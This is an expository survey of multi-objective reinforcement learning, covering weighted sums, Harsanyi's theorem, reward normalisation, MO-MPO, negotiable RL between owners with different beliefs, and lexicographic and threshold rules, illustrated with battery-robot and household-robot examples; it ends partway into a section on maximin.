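# Combining several reward functions so that an agent can still pursue each goal

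## What it means for several goals to stay attainable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events, such as plus one for delivering a parcel or minus one for a collision. Most of the theory assumes a single reward function, but many tasks have several. A warehouse robot, for example, may have to deliver parcels, conserve its battery and stay out of people's way, and each goal can have its own reward function. The designer then needs a combination rule, a formula or procedure that uses all the rewards to choose one action. The rule matters most when work on one goal uses up what another goal needs. In such cases, an agent can score well on the combined measure and still reach a state from which it can no longer achieve one of its goals.

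### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, such as the robot's position and battery charge. The agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves, often randomly, to a new state. A transition function gives the probabilities of these moves. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$.

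What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Because the world is partly random, agents work with expected returns. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $V^*(s)$ is the same quantity under the best policy there is. The Q-value of an action is the expected return of taking it now and acting well afterwards:

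$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that has learned these numbers correctly has no more planning to do, since it can take whichever action has the highest Q-value.

With several goals, the reward, the return and the Q-value each become a list of numbers, one for each goal. Single returns can always be ranked, but lists of returns sometimes can't, because each list may be higher on a different goal, as with (3, 1) and (1, 3). *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a short paper on serving people whose values differ, explains that there is therefore no full ranking of policies until someone supplies a function that maps each list to a single number.

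Some policies can be compared without such a function. If one policy does better than another on one goal and no worse on the rest, it is better on any sensible view. A policy that no other policy beats in this way is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Choosing only from the front rules out clearly inferior policies, but it usually leaves many candidates, which can easily include a policy that serves one goal perfectly and ignores the rest.

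### Attainable value

Two goals are compatible if one policy achieves the best possible return on both. They are mutually exclusive if achieving one makes the other impossible, however much time or money the agent has. For example, nobody can both hatch an egg and scramble it. Goals that compete for a shared resource fall between these cases, because whether they conflict depends on the state. A baker can make both bread and cake with enough flour, but only one of them with less.

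To say precisely what an agent can still do, take one goal at a time. The attainable value of goal $i$ in state $s$ is the highest expected return for that goal that the agent could still get from there:

$$V_i^*(s) = \max_\pi V_i^\pi(s) = \max_a Q_i^*(s,a)$$

Each goal's attainable value is its maximum under a policy chosen for that goal alone. High attainable values therefore show that each goal can be achieved separately, but not whether a single policy can achieve them all.

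For example, a robot might have enough battery for 10 steps. Goal A takes 6 steps and goal B takes 5. Finishing either one gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting.

| Steps of battery left | Attainable value of A | Attainable value of B | Can it finish both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

At the start both values are 1, yet no policy finishes both goals, because that would take 11 steps. The robot can idle for four steps without losing either option, but a fifth idle step makes A unattainable and leaves only B. If the robot instead spends its first five steps working on A, it has 5 steps of battery left, which is enough either to finish A, which needs one more step, or to complete B. A sixth step on A would finish it but leave too little battery for B.

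Now suppose each goal uses 5 units of battery. With a full battery, the robot can finish both goals only if it never wastes a step. After one idle step it can finish only one of them, but each goal's attainable value stays at 1 until the sixth idle step. A measure that tracks each goal separately therefore doesn't show when the robot loses the ability to finish both. If the designer cares about having both, they have to add the pair to the list as another goal with its own attainable value.

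Outside such simple examples, attainable values are rarely 0 or 1. If the last step of A fails half the time and can't be retried, A's attainable value is at most 0.5. With discounting, a goal at no risk of becoming unattainable may still have a low value because it is far off.

### Two readings of "can still pursue each goal"

The phrase can also mean that one policy delivers some of every goal, judged by the returns the agent actually produces. The robot with costs 6 and 5 might flip a coin each morning to choose between A and B, for an expected return of 0.5 on each. Whether that counts as serving both goals depends on how often the robot runs. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) distinguishes two criteria. The first applies the combination rule to the expected returns, which suits a policy that will run many times. The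 second applies the rule to the outcome of each episode and then takes the average. If the rule scores a policy by its worst-served goal, the coin flip gets 0.5 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, because one goal goes undone each day.

On the other reading, the agent should leave every goal open until someone chooses one. It is judged by the values that remain attainable along the way, so a robot that idles for four steps can score perfectly without achieving anything. This behaviour is useful for its option value. Suppose the robot has two possible goals and will learn after four steps which one its owner needs, with even odds. Keeping both open earns 1, compared with an average of 0.5 for picking one at random at the outset and sticking to it.

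Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, formalize this second kind of demand as modal tasks. One example is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. An ordinary reward depends only on what happens, while a modal reward also depends on what could happen, and hence on the transition function. They prove that for any one known environment some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, but that no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function is trivial. In the battery case, a penalty for dropping below 6 steps of charge while the choice is pending keeps A attainable, but the same penalty fails if A requires 7. Skalse and Abate conclude that ordinary rewards cannot capture such tasks satisfactorily, since writing one means listing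 by hand the states from which the goal is reachable. This seems right for an agent that must learn in an unfamiliar environment, but it has less force for a designer who already has a full model of the environment.

Most combination rules, including weighted sums, thresholds, rules that favour the worst-served goal and prices on a shared resource, score a policy by the reward it collects. Penalties on lost options are meant to keep goals attainable. A probability distribution over rewards can serve either purpose. If the agent expects to learn later which reward is right, it has a reason to wait and keep its options open. If it will never learn this, maximising the expected reward amounts to using a weighted sum with the probabilities as weights. Separate Q-values for each goal can also serve either purpose, depending on the rule applied to them.

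### Several sources of reward

Shelton (2000) gave an early warning, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, that merging rewards into one number can discard vital information and lead to wrong solutions. One of his examples was a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room. If the reward is the number of people paying attention, a reward of 2 doesn't show which two people they are, and the system needs to know that when one of them leaves. In other cases the sources of reward are goals, as when an elevator controller balances passengers served per minute against average waiting time. Shelton wanted to be able to change the weighting of such goals without relearning everything.

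He also saw that if each resident rewards the system with a dial, the numbers on different dials are not comparable, and a resident who turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control.

Shelton's one-way door problem has 15 states, arranged in two loops that share a central state. At the far end of each loop is a door that the agent can pass in only one direction, after which it must continue round to the centre. One source rewards passing the left door, the other rewards passing the right door, and actions go the wrong way one time in ten. Shelton noted that if the designer simply adds the two rewards, circling one loop forever is optimal and the agent has no incentive to visit the other. His own method let each source vote on the policy, and the resulting policy was to choose a loop at random at the centre and then go round it quickly.

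Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, the loops are symmetrical, so the summed reward ranks the random policy equal to the one-sided policy. Adding the rewards therefore allows the balanced outcome but doesn't favour it. Second, the agent always returns to the centre, so even when it fails to collect one of the rewards, that goal remains attainable, whereas an empty battery would rule it out permanently.

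### Is a single reward enough?

Shelton's worry conflicts with a view that has strong support in the field. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton told them after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

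*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, went further by proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It argues that in a rich environment, even a simple reward can call for many abilities. In a world like ours, an agent given one point for each round pebble would have reason to learn about tides, build tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. A single number can also represent a weighted combination of several goals. The paper adds that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases too, whereas a method built for a special case usually does not generalise.

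I would have expected the pebbles to be their best card, but for this dispute AlphaZero is better.

Programs for the game of Go had long treated openings, endgames and other skills as separate problems. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned to balance influence against territory although nobody had specified their relative value. In Go, however, influence and territory are only means to winning, so every trade-off between them can be judged by its effect on winning. A robot that serves two owners has no such final score unless someone defines one.

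In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a weighted sum can miss balanced outcomes whatever the weights, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also turned the argument from generality around. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also cover single rewards, but methods for single rewards don't cover lists in general. They found the pebble collector alarming because it resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

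The strongest argument here from Vamplew and his co-authors is that separate rewards let an agent adapt quickly when priorities change. An agent that has only seen the combined reward has no information about its parts, so it has to learn again. An agent that sees each reward separately can pursue the current mixture while learning policies for other mixtures, then switch almost at once. They concede in their shorter essay that this generally takes more computation.

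In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert discuss agents that compute a list of values and then apply a function to get one number. A commenter objected that this may just be ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated goal, but acknowledged two differences: a person can inspect the list, and a person can change the function while the agent is running.

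Whether several goals stay attainable depends partly on whether the agent receives a combined reward at each step or only at the end of an episode. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward, given at each step, can rank all policies as a combination rule does only if some weighted sum of the original rewards ranks them that way too. Strict priorities, thresholds and rules that favor the worst-served goal therefore have no equivalent reward, apart from degenerate cases. A designer can still compute the combined score at the end of an episode and give it to the agent then. But as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain, the agent then gets no feedback until the end, which slows learning, and in a random environment its state must also include a running total of each reward.

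The theorem requires the reward to put every policy in the right order, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate note that a weaker requirement, that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, can be met for any fixed policy that does not randomise. They prefer the stricter requirement because training seldom finds the optimum, so the order among imperfect policies matters in practice.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences over possible histories satisfy five axioms. Four come from classical expected utility theory: any two prospects can be compared, preferences are not circular, mixing two prospects with the same third one does not reverse their order, and for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is equally good. The fifth governs how preferences between two histories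 carry over when the same event is added to the start of both, and it determines the discounting.

Having several goals can break these conditions, as the battery robot example shows. Someone who judges by the worst-served goal's expected return rates "A for certain" and "B for certain" equally, at 0. By the axiom about mixing, a coin flip between them should be no better, yet it scores 0.5. Defenders of the single reward can answer that such a preference is incoherent. Someone who thinks that two owners deserve an equal chance would instead reject the axiom. This disagreement cannot be settled mathematically, and it is probably the main point of dispute.

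The number of goals has little effect on whether a single reward function can represent them all. Vamplew and colleagues argued against a single measure of value by pointing out that food is worth more to animals when they are hungry. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is also critical of the reward hypothesis, but it accepts that a single reward can capture these shifting weights if the state includes hunger. It attributes the difficulty to the form a drive takes, such as a minimum that the animal has to meet.

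Keeping the rewards separate also makes an agent more flexible without guaranteeing that every goal stays attainable. If a robot has 5 steps of battery left and goal A takes 6, the robot can't reach A, even if it has a perfect policy for A in memory and switches to it as soon as its owner asks.

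## Adding rewards with weights

The most common combination rule multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R_w(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_n R_n(s,a)$$

The weights are usually positive and sum to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the model of the world is uncertain, calls such rules "by far the most popular" for problems with several rewards.

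Much of the appeal of weighted sums is practical. If all goals share a discount factor, a policy's return under $R_w$ equals the same weighted sum of its returns on the separate goals, so the designer has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Any standard algorithm applies, and some optimal policy looks only at the present state. The agent doesn't need to remember how much of each reward it has collected, as it generally would under a non-linear rule. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* points out that an agent trained on a single reward therefore doesn't need the equipment for computing rewards after training, which for a robot that folds clothes may include thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment.

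### Harsanyi's theorem

The rule also has support from welfare economics, where the problem was how to combine the interests of several people. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum if they meet certain conditions. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to agents with several goals. One condition is that each goal's ranking of prospects, and the combined ranking too, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. (A prospect is a probability distribution over ways the future could go.) The other is Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good for every goal taken separately, they are equally good overall. It follows that the combined value of any prospect $p$ is

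$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where $V_i(p)$ is the expected value of $p$ for goal $i$ and $c$ is a constant. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

Pareto indifference can rule out reasonable preferences. Suppose a household robot has two jobs, cleaning the kitchen and weeding the garden. Under one plan, it does both jobs on half of the days and neither on the rest. Under another, it flips a coin each day to choose which one to do. Each job has an even chance of being done under either plan, so the condition requires the owner to be indifferent between them. But an owner who hosts dinners in the garden and has no use for one job without the other would prefer the first plan, while an owner who wants some progress every day would prefer the second. To express either preference with weights, the owner would have to add another goal, such as having both jobs done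 on the same day.

Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can replace a combination rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. They describe this theorem as Harsanyi's result carried over to reinforcement learning. It needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and compared every possible distribution over them, whereas an agent may face infinitely many histories and can bring about only the distributions that some policy produces.

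Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't show how to find them. Under Pareto indifference, they can be zero or negative. Pitis preferred Pareto indifference to stronger conditions for that reason, since a designer might want to count a sociopath's preferences negatively. The axioms also don't fix the units of each $V_i$. Multiplying one goal's values by 10 doesn't change the ranking of prospects under that goal, and dividing its weight by 10 restores the original sum. The meaning of a weight of 0.5 for both goals therefore depends on the units chosen for each.

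Pitis also found a gap between the theorem and the single reward function that designers hope to get from it. The theorem adds up whole returns, and two goals may discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, a person chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

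| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The person never starts work, even though it stays attainable and its attainable value is still 3 every morning. Pitis proved that, if goals may have different discount factors, no single Markov reward can combine them in a way that both satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and keeps today's plan for tomorrow consistent with tomorrow's choice. Pitis proposes adding some memory to the state, which requires one extra parameter per goal.

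### Compromises that no weights select

Even with a common discount factor, some reasonable policies are not optimal under any choice of weights. Suppose the household robot has one free afternoon. It can spend the whole afternoon in the kitchen, spend all of it in the garden, or divide its time equally between them, losing a tenth of the afternoon to moving its equipment. The returns, measured as the share of each job completed, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45).

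| Weight on kitchen | Score of kitchen only | Score of garden only | Score of divided afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Because the two weights sum to 1, the larger is always at least 0.5, so the policy devoted to the goal with the larger weight scores above 0.45. No choice of weights makes the divided afternoon the best policy, even though neither of the other two policies is better than it on both goals.

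We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its kitchen return on the horizontal axis and its garden return on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the score moves this line outwards, and the best policies are the last points it touches. These are always on the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The divided afternoon lies inside the straight edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a line of any slope passes it before reaching the last point. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states the general result that, for a user whose preferences are a positively weighted sum, the only policies worth considering are those on the convex hull.

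Weighted sums can still find compromises when work on each goal has diminishing returns. If the first half of an afternoon's cleaning or weeding does most of the good, an afternoon divided between them might return (0.7, 0.7). The robot would then choose to divide its time for any kitchen weight between 0.3 and 0.7. When goals are mutually exclusive, partial progress on both is worth little or nothing, so the compromises fall inside the hull and the agent pursues one goal and ignores the other. Adjusting the weights only changes which goal it pursues. As the kitchen's weight rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the robot switches from only weeding to only cleaning.

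A robot can do better on average by randomising. If it flips a coin to choose between the two jobs, its expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both goals than dividing the afternoon. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) notes that when policies may randomise, the achievable expected returns form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Every Pareto-optimal point then lies on the surface of this shape and is optimal for some choice of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this fails for policies that don't randomise, and gives a counterexample.

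As in Shelton's one-way door problem, however, the sum allows the balanced policy but doesn't favour it. At equal weights, both one-sided policies and every biased coin also score 0.5. Qiu and colleagues conclude that weights give the designer poor control over the result even when policies can randomise. Kubo and colleagues add that, in practice, methods based on weighted sums tend to return corners of the polytope, and the result can jump from one corner to another as the weights change.

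A designer can get around this by mixing policies at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that when randomising is allowed, a finite set of policies can include an optimal policy for every choice of weights, even though the hull may contain infinitely many policies. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, such a set is also enough to build policies for any other rule that never penalises a gain. The designer could therefore use weights to find the corner policies and then choose among them at random, but would need some other rule to set the probabilities, because the weights do not determine them.

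Like the battery robot's coin flip, the lottery serves only one goal in any episode. An owner who needs some progress on both goals every day should prefer the divided afternoon, even though its averages are lower. To express that preference, the owner needs a non-linear rule, such as one that favours the worst-served goal.

A further weakness concerns goals that the agent isn't currently pursuing. Under a weighted sum, the value of a state is the score of the best single policy from there:

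$$V_w^*(s) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi(s)$$

The best score on the weighted sum of rewards differs from the weighted sum of the attainable values, because each attainable value may need its own policy. For example, the robot with 10 steps of battery needs 6 steps for goal A and 5 for goal B, so it can't finish both. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, its best score is 0.6, from finishing A. If someone locks the door to B, the attainable value of B falls from 1 to 0, but the best score is still 0.6. The robot would therefore lock the door itself for even a slight gain on A.

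### Units and normalisation

In the kitchen and garden example, both returns were shares of a job, which made the weights easy to interpret. But rewards are seldom in the same units. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) imagine a vacuuming robot that is rewarded per square foot of floor and penalized per kilowatt-hour of energy and per newton of force. They note that designers must find suitable weights by trial and error.

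Suppose the household robot's designer starts rewarding weeding by the number of garden beds weeded instead of the share of the garden weeded, and there are ten beds. A full afternoon of weeding now returns 10, while a clean kitchen still returns 1. The robot cleans the kitchen only if $w > 10(1-w)$, so the kitchen's weight $w$ must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. With equal weights, the robot always weeds, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed.

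The obvious remedy is to rescale each goal's return $G_i$ before adding. One method divides by the range:

$$\tilde{G}_i = \frac{G_i - G_i^{\min}}{G_i^{\max} - G_i^{\min}}$$

This puts the worst return at 0 and the best at 1, and it undoes the change to garden beds. The maximum is the highest return attainable from the starting state, so the designer has to solve the problem once for each goal before combining them. The minimum is harder to justify. Suppose the robot could also flood the kitchen, for a return of −9. The kitchen's range is now 10 instead of 1, so a clean kitchen scores 1 and a neglected one scores 0.9. The robot again cleans only if the kitchen's weight exceeds 10/11, so a policy that nobody would choose has changed which job the robot does. The designer can exclude the flood by taking the minimum over Pareto-optimal policies only, but then the kitchen's range depends on which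 other goals are included.

Another method divides each return by its standard deviation over some sample of the agent's behaviour. This avoids relying on the two extremes, but the result depends on whose behaviour the designer samples and when. Suppose an untrained agent achieves goal 1 in half of its episodes and goal 2 in one out of a hundred, with a reward of 1 for each success. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so after rescaling, a success is worth 2 on goal 1 and about 10 on goal 2. If the agent improves until it achieves goal 2 half the time, and the designer recalculates, a success on goal 2 is worth only 2 as well. The effective weights therefore change as the agent learns, even if the designer keeps the stated weights fixed. If the agent has never achieved a goal, the standard deviation is 0 and the rescaled return is undefined, which is a problem if the designer wants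 the agent to still be able to pursue that goal.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues cite earlier systems that rescaled the agent's learning targets during training so that every task would count equally. The choice of scale also matters when training language models on several rewards.

### Limiting each goal's influence on the policy

Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind proposed MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), a method in which preferences between goals don't depend on the rewards' units. The designer expresses these preferences by setting a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each goal $k$ may move the policy at each update. A larger limit gives the goal more influence. The method measures movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

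Each update begins with a separate Q-function for every goal, which estimates the return on that goal if the agent carries on with its current policy. For each goal, the algorithm then looks for the distribution over actions that scores best on that goal's Q-values while staying within the limit, on average over the states visited. The answer is

$$q_k(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}}{Z_k(s)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$$

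where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy and $Z_k(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with higher Q-values become more likely, and the temperature $\eta_k$ controls by how much. The designer doesn't set the temperature. The algorithm computes it from $\epsilon_k$, and if someone multiplies the reward for goal $k$ by 20, both $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$ rise twentyfold and the change cancels out. Finally, the algorithm fits one new policy to all of these distributions together, with a separate limit on how much the policy as a whole may change.

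The simplest test had a single decision with three options. One was best for the first goal, one for the second, and one was a compromise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with a version of the same algorithm that used a weighted sum of the Q-values. With rewards on similar scales, both methods chose the compromise when the goals had equal preference, and otherwise chose the best option for the preferred goal. They then multiplied the first goal's rewards by 20. The weighted sum now chose the option that was best for the first goal, even with a weight of 0.9 on the second, while MO-MPO's choices stayed the same. Varying MO-MPO's limits also produced policies that split probability between two options, whereas training with weights quickly put all the probability on one.

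They also used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The episode ends when the agent takes a treasure, so it can take only one. Of the ten Pareto-optimal outcomes, trying weights in steps of 0.01 found eight, and MO-MPO found all ten. The researchers expected that better-chosen weights would have found the other two, so this result shows only that MO-MPO's limits were easier to search over than weights.

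The advantage was larger in a simulation of a running humanoid that had to balance speed against energy use. The researchers compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies covers. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 18% larger than the weighted sum's with the original energy penalty, and more than two and a half times as large after the researchers multiplied that penalty by 10. They also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole while limiting the force on its wrist. The arm improved on both goals throughout training with MO-MPO, but concentrated on one at first with weights. Each of these learning curves came from a single trained policy. The weighted sum had the larger hypervolume on a task of copying human movement, which had five mostly compatible goals. The researchers attributed its extra coverage to policies that gave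 one goal too much or too little priority.

The limits have mixed effects on whether goals stay attainable. Because a goal has one temperature for all states, it influences the policy most where its Q-values differ most between actions, which includes states where a wrong action would make the goal unattainable. However, these Q-values assume that the agent continues with its current policy. If that policy already fails to pursue a goal, the goal's Q-values look the same for every action, even one that closes off the last way to reach it. Ignoring scale can also discard important information. If two goals have equal limits, they get equal influence even when one has much more at stake, so the designer has to consider the stakes when setting the limits.

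### Owners with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. When rewards stand for different people, those people may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights can then leave everyone worse off by their own judgment.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to getting half the cake, which is worth 20 to each of them.

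A robot with fixed weights can't do this. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot may break ties by colour, but Critch checked these cases too, and one of the owners still expects less than 27.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner assigned to what the robot has since observed:

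$$w_j \;\longrightarrow\; w_j \, P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions})$$

The robot must also use each owner's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that owner. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's share is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. The arrangement works like a bet with control over the robot as the stake. When the owners have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights doesn't change and Harsanyi's rule applies again.

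Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent and ran it in FrozenLake, a grid world with a slippery surface. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Under the second owner's beliefs, the probability of eight successes in a row was only $0.8^8$, or about 17%, compared with 100% under the first owner's.

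In a slippery world, the agent's first move went astray. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight immediately fell to 0. It can never recover, because each update multiplies the existing weight. Goal 1 might still be a few steps away, but the agent no longer has a reason to go there. Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing owner would expect at each point, using 100 simulated runs based on that owner's beliefs. The second owner's expected reward stayed up until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply, while the first owner's fell sharply after the first slip. They ran this test because an owner who foresees losing may be tempted to end the cooperation.

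Pitis objects that these bets can be bad for the people who make them. If the cake is actually equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob get an average of 15 each from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot with better information than its owners would predict this, and Pitis suggests first trying to get the owners to agree on the probabilities. Critch defends the bet because of what happens if they can't agree. Each owner judges the deal by their own beliefs before signing, and one who finds it unattractive may prefer to get a separate robot. Separate robots mean domestic disputes for a couple, and Critch feared they would lead to an arms race between two states.

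Critch's rule still needs starting weights. Pareto optimality doesn't determine them, since a robot that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too. The owners have to bargain over the weights, taking into account what each could get without a deal. Alice may gain by exaggerating how well she would do alone.

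## Thresholds, priorities and rules that favour the worst-served goal

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one goal trades against another. Designers often have preferences that a fixed rate can't express, such as putting safety before speed or giving extra help to whichever goal is doing worst. They use non-linear rules to try to express these preferences directly.

Suppose an agent can choose among three policies whose returns on two goals are (10, 0), (6, 3) and (4, 4). If it maximises a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, it chooses (10, 0) when the first goal's weight is above 3/7, (4, 4) when it is below 1/3, and (6, 3) in between. The designer has to find the right weight for each set of options. For example, at a weight of 0.4 the agent chooses (6, 3), but if the first policy improves to (12, 0), the agent switches to it and gets no return on the second goal.

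### Strict priorities

Under a lexicographic rule, the agent maximises its return on the most important goal and uses the next most important goal only to break ties. It chooses (10, 0) if the first goal is more important and (4, 4) if the second is. It never chooses (6, 3), because in either case another policy has a higher return on the more important goal.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can learn such a policy by trial and error. Their agent keeps separate Q-values for each goal. In each state it starts with all available actions and discards those whose Q-value for the first goal is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best. It repeats the test on the remaining actions with the second goal, and so on down the list, then picks at random from what is left. The learning rule needs a matching change:

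$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Delta_i(s')$ contains only the actions that pass the tests for every goal above $i$. If the agent took the maximum over all actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, its value estimates for the second goal would include rewards it could collect only by sacrificing the first.

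Without the tolerance, the lower goals would hardly ever affect the choice, because learned Q-values are almost never exactly equal. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the Q-values of any two actions and some more standard conditions hold. They concede that this gap generally can't be known in advance. For the top two goals, they also prove that the eventual shortfall is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ for any tolerance $\tau$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound allows small losses at each step to add up to 10.

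A large tolerance also weakens the priority order. If the three policies above were actions in a single decision, both (10, 0) and (6, 3) would pass the first test with a tolerance of 4. They differ by only 3 on the second goal, so both would pass the second test too, and the agent would pick between them at random. It would reliably choose (6, 3) only if the second goal had its own tolerance of less than 3.

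One advantage of strict priorities is that the designer doesn't need to know how much safety is attainable, because the agent gets as much as it can before turning to performance. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent can behave unsafely while learning. Skalse and colleagues also give a version that adjusts the policy directly, maximising each goal while keeping higher-priority goals near the level already reached. In effect, this version optimises a weighted sum whose weights the algorithm keeps changing.

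Under a strict priority order, a lower goal affects the agent's choice only among options that are equally good for the higher goals. If goal A ranks first, the battery robot will finish A and run out of power before finishing B. If a detour raised A's chance of success from 99.8% to 99.9% but made B unattainable, the robot would have to take it.

### Thresholds

With a threshold, the first goal takes priority only until its return is high enough. Skalse and Abate define one such rule for two goals and a threshold $c$. Policies that fall short of $c$ on the first goal rank by their return on that goal, and policies that reach it rank by their return on the second. A policy that reaches the threshold always ranks above one that doesn't. If $c = 5$, policies with returns (10, 0) and (6, 3) both reach the threshold, and the agent chooses (6, 3) because its return on the second goal is higher.

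Another of their rules gives every goal a threshold and counts how many thresholds each policy reaches. With thresholds of 5 and 3, only (6, 3) reaches both. If the designer raises the second threshold to 4, each of the three policies reaches exactly one, so the rule ranks them equally.

This sensitivity is the usual complaint about thresholds. If the designer sets the first goal's threshold too high, say at 11, no policy reaches it, so the agent works only on that goal and chooses (10, 0), which leaves the other goal with nothing. If the threshold is too low, the agent stops trying to improve on the first goal even when it could do so with little loss to the second. The designer faces a similar choice with methods that treat the minimum as a constraint and learn how heavily to penalise violations.

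An agent scored by how many goals meet their thresholds will also abandon any goal whose threshold it can't reach, because partial progress on that goal is worth nothing. That makes sense for delivering a parcel, where half the journey is useless, but not for cleaning a kitchen, where a partial job still helps.

### Maximin and the product of returns

The maximin rule scores a policy by its worst-served goal:

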